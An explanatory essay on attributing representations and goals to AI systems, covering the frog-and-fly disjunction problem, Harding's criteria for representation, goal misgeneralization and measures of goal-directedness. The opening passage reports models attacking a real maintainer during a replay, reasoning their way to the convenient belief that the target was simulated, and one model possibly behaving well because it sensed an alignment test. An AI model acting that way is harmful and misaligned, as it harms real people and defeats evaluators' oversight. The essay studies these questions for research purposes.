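The summaries still contained the model's own list of next steps, which began with the attack. The model may have followed this plan without reconsidering it, and the direct question may have prompted it to think about harm for the first time. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Removing the plan from the summary, or asking the question and then letting the model continue, would test this explanation.

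The size of the gap also depends on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three, including Mythos 5. A model might agree that attacking would cause harm because of how the question is worded, without having concluded that the target is real.

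Alternatively, the model may have recognised the replay as a simulation, in which case it was right to think that nobody would be hurt. Only 9 percent of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning about whether the replies to its commands were simulated. This makes the explanation less likely, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main comparison because it recognised simulations too often.

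Järviniemi and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning": the model tends to reach conclusions that allow it to finish its task. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. This suggests that the attack led to the stated belief rather than the reverse, which would explain why changing the facts made so little difference.

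They also found that every clearly invalid argument the models gave supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards convenient conclusions than it seems, because the maintainer was real. A model arguing that the maintainer was real had good arguments available, while a model arguing that the maintainer was simulated needed bad ones. To distinguish bias from ordinary mistakes, researchers would need cases in which the convenient conclusion is true. A biased model should make fewer mistakes in those cases, whereas a model that is just bad at recognising simulations should make about as many as before.

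A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack in the replay, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It may have held back because of the harm to a real person or because of the signs of a test. These two cues occurred together in the experiment, like the coin and the wall, so its good behaviour there doesn't show what it would do if a real person could be harmed but nothing suggested a test.

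## The frog, the fly and what a detector represents

For decades, philosophers have debated a case with the same structure as the coin and the wall. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at small dark pellets moved past it. In its usual surroundings, most small, dark, moving things are flies, so either description fits what the frog catches. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal in the frog's visual system represents a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. The answer determines whether the signal is an error when a pellet triggers it.

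### What the recordings showed

The physiology comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues laid frogs on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. They used magnets to move objects around the inside of a grey hemisphere in front of one eye, and recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve. Almost all the fibres belonged to four groups, which responded respectively to sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming.

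Philosophers adopted the fibres that responded to small convex shapes as their example. These fibres fired when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field, but not when a long straight edge crossed it. They did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They fired strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together.

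Lettvin and colleagues named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most, so they called these fibres "convexity detectors", though they were also tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Both names fit the recordings, because the paper reports no comparison between flies and inedible objects that look and move like flies.

The experiment did not test what makes a frog snap, since the frogs were lying still. The paper's introduction says that a frog leaps at anything with the size and movement of an insect or worm, and that it will starve among motionless food, but describes no test of either claim. The fibres kept firing after an object had moved into view and stopped, so "small, dark and moving" is only a rough description of what triggers them. The pellets and the idea of a single detector that makes the frog snap come from later philosophical discussions. In the real frog,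 all four groups of fibres send signals to the same region of the brain.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a signal represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows the problem with an example in which Joan sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. On this theory, her belief must mean "a cat or a small fox", which is true. Every mistake becomes correct in the same way. The frog's signal would mean "fly or pellet", so the frog could never be wrong about a pellet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a claim that joins alternatives with "or".

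Teleological theories try to solve it by appealing to biological functions. On the usual account, an organ's function is what natural selection favoured it for doing. A pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, even if damage prevents it from doing so. A signal that has a function can fail to perform it, which leaves room for error. The theories differ over which function matters.

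### Food, appearance or nothing definite

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on the part of the animal that uses it. In the frog, this is the system that darts out the tongue, and its function is to provide food. The signal means whatever had to be true when it helped this system do its job in the past. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means "frog food", and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The signal need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for ancestral frogs to benefit.

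One objection is that the frog needed more than food. The fly also had to be free of disease, and there had to be no hungry crow nearby, so the signal seems to mean "healthy food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if it could detect disease and crows, which it can't.

Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection is harder to answer. He imagines colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here". But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk towards it.

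This is a cue-conflict test, and the kimu follow red. Millikan accepts the odd result and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Carolyn Price defends the theory by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Avoiding predators explains why the habit spread, but interpreting the state as representing red better predicts what a kimu will do next.

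In Karen Neander's theory, what a signal means depends on the part of the animal that produces it. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and natural selection favoured it for responding to them. It can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting food. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and it is correct even when that thing is a pellet. The visual system also responds to the light that the object reflects, but Neander excludes light from the signal's meaning because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

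Neander's theory allows for a frog to be wrong, though some critics worried that it would not. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and Neander counts these attempts as errors. A more serious objection is to the theory's requirement that a signal represent only what can cause it. Todd Ganson points out that animals judge distance partly from visual cues that are statistically related to distance but not caused by it. Neander's theory has trouble explaining how the resulting signals can represent distance.

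In Fred Dretske's theory, a signal indicates a fly if, under suitable background conditions, it guarantees that a fly is there. A signal therefore can't indicate a fly that isn't there, but a signal whose function is to indicate flies can fail to do so. Dretske's example was bacteria containing tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which in the ocean leads them down to the oxygen-poor sediment they need. A person with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their death. This counts as misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske conceded that the function could be described either way.

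In 1986 Dretske therefore added that a creature's signal has a definite content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by new cues, such as their buzz or smell, its signal would match flies rather than any fixed list of cues. Lettvin and colleagues describe the frog's visual operations as genetically built in. If the frog can't learn new ways to detect its prey, then on Dretske's view its signal represents neither flies nor moving specks in particular.

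The learning requirement seems to rule out content for any innate form of perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition. Learning also may not remove the ambiguity. If every fly a frog learns from is also a small, dark, moving thing, its training rewards responses to both. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also locates the difficulty for Dretske's account in the learning period.

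### Whether selection can tell the difference

Fodor's objection applies to all theories that rely on selection. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings, being a fly and being a small, dark, moving thing are coextensive, meaning that exactly the same things have both properties. Every frog that ate well by snapping at flies also ate well by snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the record of which frogs survived fits both descriptions of the frog's target.

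In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor holds that "selected for" behaves like "believes that". Someone can believe that a fly is nearby without believing that a black nuisance is nearby, even if all the black nuisances in the area are flies. Similarly, on his view, a mechanism selected for catching flies does not have to be selected for catching "ambient black nuisances". A teleological theory therefore has to show both that catching flies helped frogs survive and that frogs were selected for catching them under the description "flies".

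*Darwin and Disjunction* argues in reply that a signal counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists could not otherwise state the generalisations of foraging theory, the theory of how animals search for food. Getting enough food is an evolutionary problem for a frog, while encountering dark specks is not. But this shows only which description is useful for explaining the frog's evolution. A scientist studying its eyesight might need the description in terms of dark specks.

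Neander replies that two properties can occur together while only one of them causes the response. The frog's eye responds to an object's size and movement, even if the object is a pellet, and not to the features that make an insect a fly. An experimenter can check this with pellets even if no wild frog has ever met one. Neander determines what the eye represents mostly by what it is sensitive to, and uses the history of selection mainly to distinguish normal responses from those of a damaged frog.

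The causes of the frog's success still don't determine one answer, because the object's appearance triggered the signal and its food value kept the frog alive. This problem would remain even if many dark specks were inedible, so it is separate from Fodor's. Millikan and Neander pick different links in this causal chain.

Nicholas Agar proposes that the signal represents "small, dark, moving food", which combines the two links. Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties so often occur together. The table shows whether the signal would be correct under each theory if a fly, a moving pellet or a small dark worm set it off.

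| Theory | What the signal means | Fly | Pellet | Worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Anything that sets it off | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Millikan | Frog food | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Martínez | A fly | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
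| Dretske (1986), if the frog can't learn new ways to detect prey | Nothing definite | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

All the theories can accept the same facts about the frog's eye, behaviour and ancestors, so more experiments on frogs would not show which theory is right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reviews about thirty years of attempts to solve the problem and concludes that none is satisfactory. Some philosophers accept that the frog's signal has no single content. Karl Bergman argues that this indeterminacy is mild, rather like vagueness, and that it explains why the disagreement has lasted so long.

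### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from this literature into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

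Harding offers these as building blocks that philosophers with different theories can share, not as a complete definition.

A probe tests the first criterion. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average loss on new inputs can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If Z has two equally likely values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, add that ripples in a pond can carry information about the letters someone threw in without representing them.

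The second criterion requires an intervention in which the researcher edits the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If it used the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 percent. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, even if it made the output worse. Harding regards the erasure method used on BERT as a rough version of this test.

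To test the third criterion, the researcher starts with one of the system's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes identify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activations misrepresented the word.

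### What the third criterion leaves open

The misrepresentation test does not settle which of two correlated properties a signal represents, because it requires only that the signal could be wrong on some occasion. Suppose a frog is about to snap at a pellet. If the signal means "food", it is wrong, and switching it off corrects the error and prevents a wasted snap, so "food" passes the test. If the signal means "small, dark and moving", it is right about the pellet and needs no correction. But "small, dark and moving" can pass on another occasion, when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at a hand and switching the signal off prevents the error.

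The test also depends on what counts as doing better. Switching off the signal for a pellet is an improvement if the frog's task is to eat, but not if its task is to catch small moving objects. Harding avoids this question by having the researcher specify the task. *Use and usability* (2026) argues more generally that misrepresentation makes sense only relative to an assumed task or an assumed format in which the system can use information. For example, if a brain area responds to a face-like object as it does to a face, this is an error only if we assume the task is to detect real faces.

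A small network gives another example of content that depends on an assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to the hierarchical equality task, in which a network compares the items within two pairs. If the items are assumed to stand for faces, one of the network's variables can represent that two faces have the same expression. The variable is about expressions only because of this assumption. Given the assumption, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented two faces when it treats different items as the same and gives the wrong answer.

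Harding's framework can separate two correlated properties because its second and third criteria require an intervention on one property to leave others alone. Harding suggests intervening on inputs where the two properties differ. If no edit can change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent. The philosophers' frog has a single signal, so switching off "food" also switches off "small, dark and moving", and the requirement can't be met.

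Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not require the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own criteria for beliefs in language models and considers the misrepresentation criterion redundant for that purpose.

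Those who keep it may still disagree about particular cases. Harding says misrepresentation can come from a fault in the part of the system that produces the activations, or from a change in the kind of input the system receives. Harding notes that followers of Neander's approach usually accept only the first source. If a network works as it did in training but gives a wrong answer on a new kind of input, they would say it had represented the input correctly, as the frog's eye does with a pellet.

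## When reliance on a cue counts as pursuing a proxy goal

The frog debate is about what a single signal represents, but attributing a goal is a claim about a whole agent. A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions tend to bring about, so an agent can rely on a cue in its input without pursuing that cue. The skin classifier relies on ink but is not pursuing it, because it does nothing to produce any.

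An agent can also rely on one thing because it wants another. If coins have always been next to walls, an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants walls both have good reason to head for a wall. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. People can work out what a dog believes about unattended food by watching it, because they know it wants food. With a language model, both the beliefs and the drives are uncertain. Many combinations of the two give the same predictions, and there may be no fact about which combination the model has.

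### What a goal adds to reliance

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, hold that a goal guides rational behaviour and combines with knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this connection with knowledge to distinguish goals from habits. In one test, they move the water in a maze that a rat knows well, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take the change as evidence of a goal.

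A trained network with fixed parameters and no memory can't learn that a place has stopped being rewarding, so it would fail the rat's test whatever its goal. Researchers can look for other signs.

| Sign of a goal | Test | What a mere response to a cue might do |
|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuit from new starting points | Start the agent somewhere unfamiliar | Repeat memorised moves or wander |
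| Recovery from obstacles | Block the agent's path or undo its progress | Give up or push against the barrier |
| Choice of means | Offer only an indirect route to the outcome | Ignore the route |
| An internal target that can be changed | Edit the part of the network that seems to hold the target | Become incompetent instead of pursuing a new target |

No single sign is enough to show that a system is pursuing a goal. A thermostat restores the temperature after someone opens a window, and anyone can change its target, but it has no choice of means. The CoinRun agent copes with new levels and gets past obstacles, but nobody has reported whether it would move left if that were needed to get further right. The mouse that always goes to the corner has to find routes through unfamiliar mazes, and these often lead away from the corner at first, so the case that it is pursuing a goal is stronger.

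### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of competent pursuit, based on earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a policy took in a test. Either the policy is an agent, which acts to earn some reward R, or it is a device, which follows a fixed rule d. Since researchers know neither the reward nor the rule in advance, each explanation averages over a list of possibilities:

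P(τ | agent) = Σ P(R) P(τ | R), summed over the possible rewards

P(τ | device) = Σ P(d) P(τ | d), summed over the possible rules

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable if we assume it is an agent than if we assume it is a device. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals, because the probability of a goal R given a path τ is proportional to P(R) P(τ | R).

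The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. An agent's goal was equally likely to be any accessible square or the marked goal, wherever it was. Agents made some share of their moves at random and otherwise took the best step towards their goal, and the calculation averaged over all possible shares. A device could detect only whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and it had one preferred action for each.

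The researchers scripted the paths instead of training a network. In the misgeneralising paths, the policy took the shortest route from a random start to where the goal used to be. The capability-failure paths imitated a policy that had memorised one route. This policy moved at random for 50 steps, but if it met the memorised route, it followed that route to the end.

| Path | −log P(τ \| agent) | −log P(τ \| device) | Odds of agent to device |
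|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 |
| Robust pursuit of a moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 490 million to 1 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions. If A is the number for the agent and D the number for the device, and both explanations are equally probable beforehand, then

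P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

For the misgeneralising path, A − D is −15.9, so the probability of an agent is above 99.9999 percent. For the capability failure, A − D is 3, so the probability is 4.7 percent. Langosco and colleagues report 6.7 percent, which corresponds to an A − D of 2.6, so rounding probably explains the discrepancy.

Calling the capability failure a "device" means less than it seems to, because the device explanation predicted the path no better than random guessing. Guessing 50 moves at random from four directions gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device explanation ranked first because the goals on the list predicted the path even less well.

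The odds of 8 million to 1 also depend on how little information the devices received. In an open grid, the rule "go up as far as the top row, then right" would predict many paths to the top-right corner. This rule was not on the list, because the devices had no input showing which row they were in. Langosco and colleagues, who used the calculation only for this grid, acknowledge that sensible probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments.

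### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. This method does not require a list of devices.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and the mouse goes the right way 80 percent of the time. A perfect optimiser would be a poor model of this mouse, so they consider optimisers at every level of competence. Each of these is as random as its level of success allows, which for a single decision means that

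P(action) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, the choice is random, and a larger β makes the better action more likely. The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives the correct action a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

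Two utility functions that agree on every tested input must get the same score. Suppose that in the two-cue corridor, one utility function rewards reaching the coin and another rewards reaching the wall. On the training levels, each action has the same utility under both, so they make identical predictions for every β, and no policy could score differently on them. The scores can differ only if some levels put the coin and the wall on opposite sides. For the policy with the score 0.4C + 0.6W, which follows the wall whenever the two disagree, the results would be:

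| Levels where coin and wall disagree | Score for reaching the wall | Score for reaching the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the policy always avoids the coin, and MacDermott and colleagues treat consistent avoidance as no less goal-directed than consistent pursuit. They mention a version of the measure that would make this score negative. Even that version could not distinguish an agent that seeks walls from one that avoids coins if every level contained a conflict, but it can if some levels contain a conflict and others don't.

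A high score for a proxy also doesn't show that training went wrong. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best possible policies for a small grid in which the rewarded region covered one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because doing well became easier and so provided less evidence of a goal. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest rewarded squares and so behaved as if only those squares were rewarded.

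The measure can't always separate means from ends either. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. And if the utility function can reward the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this second problem by defining goals over outcomes instead of actions.

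### Missing a goal through lack of ability

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's results with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks had some random error. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated the height of one block, then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's towers 16. The model's goal-directedness would be 0.5, because its improvement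 over random pairs is half the simulated builder's.

Most of the models the researchers tested in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. To test recovery from setbacks, the researchers also made a 15-block tower collapse partway through and recorded whether the model started again.

These tests use the goal stated in the prompt. To identify a proxy goal, a researcher would have to compute the formula for each candidate goal and compare the results. In CoinRun, the problem of beliefs arises again, because a network that can't detect a coin away from the wall can do no better than run right and collect some coins by accident. The agent would score close to 1 for pursuing the coin, even though it ignores every coin it passes. To conclude that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, we would need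 evidence that it can detect moved coins, but the experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggested that information about moved coins doesn't reach the later layers.

### What past behaviour reveals about a new setting

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an ideal agent's past behaviour determines its choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions in training, and that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

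In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, is 1 in 40 percent of the training cases. The system will now treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at 1. Two internal models fit the training data equally well. One predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80 percent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. The other predicts 40 percent for treatment 1 and 80 percent for treatment 0. An observer can conclude only that the system expects treatment 1 to have an advantage between −0.4 and 0.8, so it might choose either treatment.

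Their theorem gives a simple rule for cases like this one, where the agent's choice doesn't affect the variable that changes and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of training cases in which the variable already had its new value. An observer can rule out an action only if, in those cases, some other action had an average utility higher by more than

(1 − p) / p

When p is 0.4, this is 1.5, but two utilities can't differ by more than 1. So observers can't rule anything out unless the new value was present in more than half of the training cases. If the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, observers can never rule anything out.

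This seems to conflict with the CoinRun results. If we treat a level as a single decision, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels gives a threshold of 49, so an observer should learn nothing from those levels about how the agent will treat a moved coin. Yet training on them made Langosco's agents much more likely to collect a moved coin. The theorem covers every internal model that fits the data, including models in which some hidden factor affects both the coin's position and the value of reaching it. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if observers can rule out some of these factors, as they can when a program places the coin at random. Training may also make some models that fit the data more likely than others.

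The bounds widen if the system might be optimising a proxy. Suppose that when the medical marker shows that a patient is healthy, the patient is also healthy by the system's own standard at least 90 percent of the time. The expected advantage of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the marker, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

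An experimenter can design new environments for an agent as well as watch it. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that such experiments can in principle identify the agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions.

### The case against objective measurement

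*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because every measurement depends on how the researcher chooses to model goals and agents. In one of its examples, a mouse that may or may not want cheese is in a grid that contains none. Every route is then equally good, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese.

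MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard note that this score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence, and a researcher could get that evidence by adding cheese. The example shows that some environments are uninformative, and the corridor's training levels are too.

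Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. One can ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether it would still come if someone separated the cheese into its ingredients. Adding a statement to the description of a goal gives a narrower goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two an agent is pursuing. Each experiment can separate two descriptions, but there are always more. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "something small, dark and moving".

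They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal with different mechanisms, and because a goal may depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained probes to predict from a network's parameters which task it had learned, but the probes did no better than chance.

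This experiment only weakly supports the general claim. Separately trained networks can arrange the same computation differently, so comparing their raw parameters is much harder than reading one network's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a flaw in the probes may explain the result. They also did not intervene on the networks, unlike the researchers who redirected the maze and Sokoban agents.

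### Real patterns and internal targets

Both sides appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that there is therefore no underlying property to measure.

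But Dennett also held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing. Probabilities can be converted into description lengths. In the grid experiment, describing the misgeneralising path takes about 20 bits if the policy is assumed to be an agent and about 43 if it is assumed to be a device. Anyone who uses the same lists of goals and devices will get the same saving of 23 bits, so the saving does not depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly argues that if attributing agency to a system is useful, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

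In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude that a claim about agency is always relative to a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the agent and a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a rule, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. They suggest predictive usefulness as one way to choose a frame. A claim can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A train's speed also depends on a frame, and people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed.

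A realist would say that whether an agent has a goal depends on its internal structure, and that successful prediction is only evidence of one. Suppose two policies always take the shortest route to the same square of a 20 by 20 grid. One looks up each move in a table with an entry for every square. The other stores the target's coordinates and calculates a route. They behave identically, so every behavioural measure gives them the same score. But changing the two stored coordinates makes the second policy take the shortest route to a new target, while redirecting the first could require rewriting hundreds of entries. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions like these to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal.

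Someone who wants to retrain or edit an agent needs to know which kind it is, and behaviour alone would not reveal this. Editing a stored target doesn't show what the target represents. Researchers were able to redirect a maze agent by changing a single activation, but that activation may have represented the cheese's location rather than the agent's goal. Even if an agent clearly stored a target, it could still be unclear whether the target represented "coin" or "coin beside a wall". Many mechanisms can implement the same goal, so failing to find a single stored target doesn't prove that there is no goal.

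### Goals relative to a list of alternatives

The same goal can be described in different ways. Abel and Ho borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They treat a reward function as the form of a goal, and the preferences it expresses among policies as its meaning. Doubling every utility and adding 3 changes the form but not the meaning, because the ranking of policies stays the same.

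Adding intermediate rewards can also preserve the meaning, if they have the right form. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards each day's improvement to stay motivated. If getting slower carries no penalty, the runner can collect endless rewards by alternately slowing down and improving. With a matching penalty, the best policy is the same as for the original goal.

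On this view, whether "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" mean the same thing depends on which levels are considered. The two goals rank all policies identically on the training levels, so no fact about those levels could make only one of them the agent's goal. An experiment can distinguish them on a wider set of levels, where they rank policies differently.

The form a researcher chooses also limits which goals can appear on the list. Abel and Ho cite a proof that reward functions that depend only on the current state can't express certain preferences. Suppose an agent must turn left or right at each of two junctions, and its goal is to turn the same way at both. A reward function for this goal must give left-left and right-right more than left-right and right-left. But if each turn earns a fixed reward, the two consistent policies have the same combined total as the two inconsistent ones,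 so they can't both earn more than each inconsistent policy. A researcher who considered only such rewards would attribute some other goal to this agent.

These points support attributing a proxy goal relative to stated alternatives. For CoinRun, the claim would be that moving right explains the agent's behaviour on levels with moved coins and permeable walls better than pursuing the coin or the end wall does. This is more modest than saying that the agent wants to go right, and a new alternative could overturn it. Langosco and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They accept that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and say that the existence of a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

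The best explanation on a list may still be a bad one. Including devices and random behaviour among the alternatives guards against this, as the capability failure in the grid shows, provided that the devices are good enough to be serious competitors. The list should also include agents that have the intended goal but a mistaken belief, such as an agent that wants coins but can recognise them only beside walls.

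The granularity objection then becomes less damaging, because a researcher only needs to separate descriptions that would lead to different decisions. Someone who plans to use the maze-solving mouse in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere needs to know whether it pursues the cheese or the corner. They don't need to know whether it pursues the corner itself or the last open square on the way there, unless they use a maze where those two are in different places.
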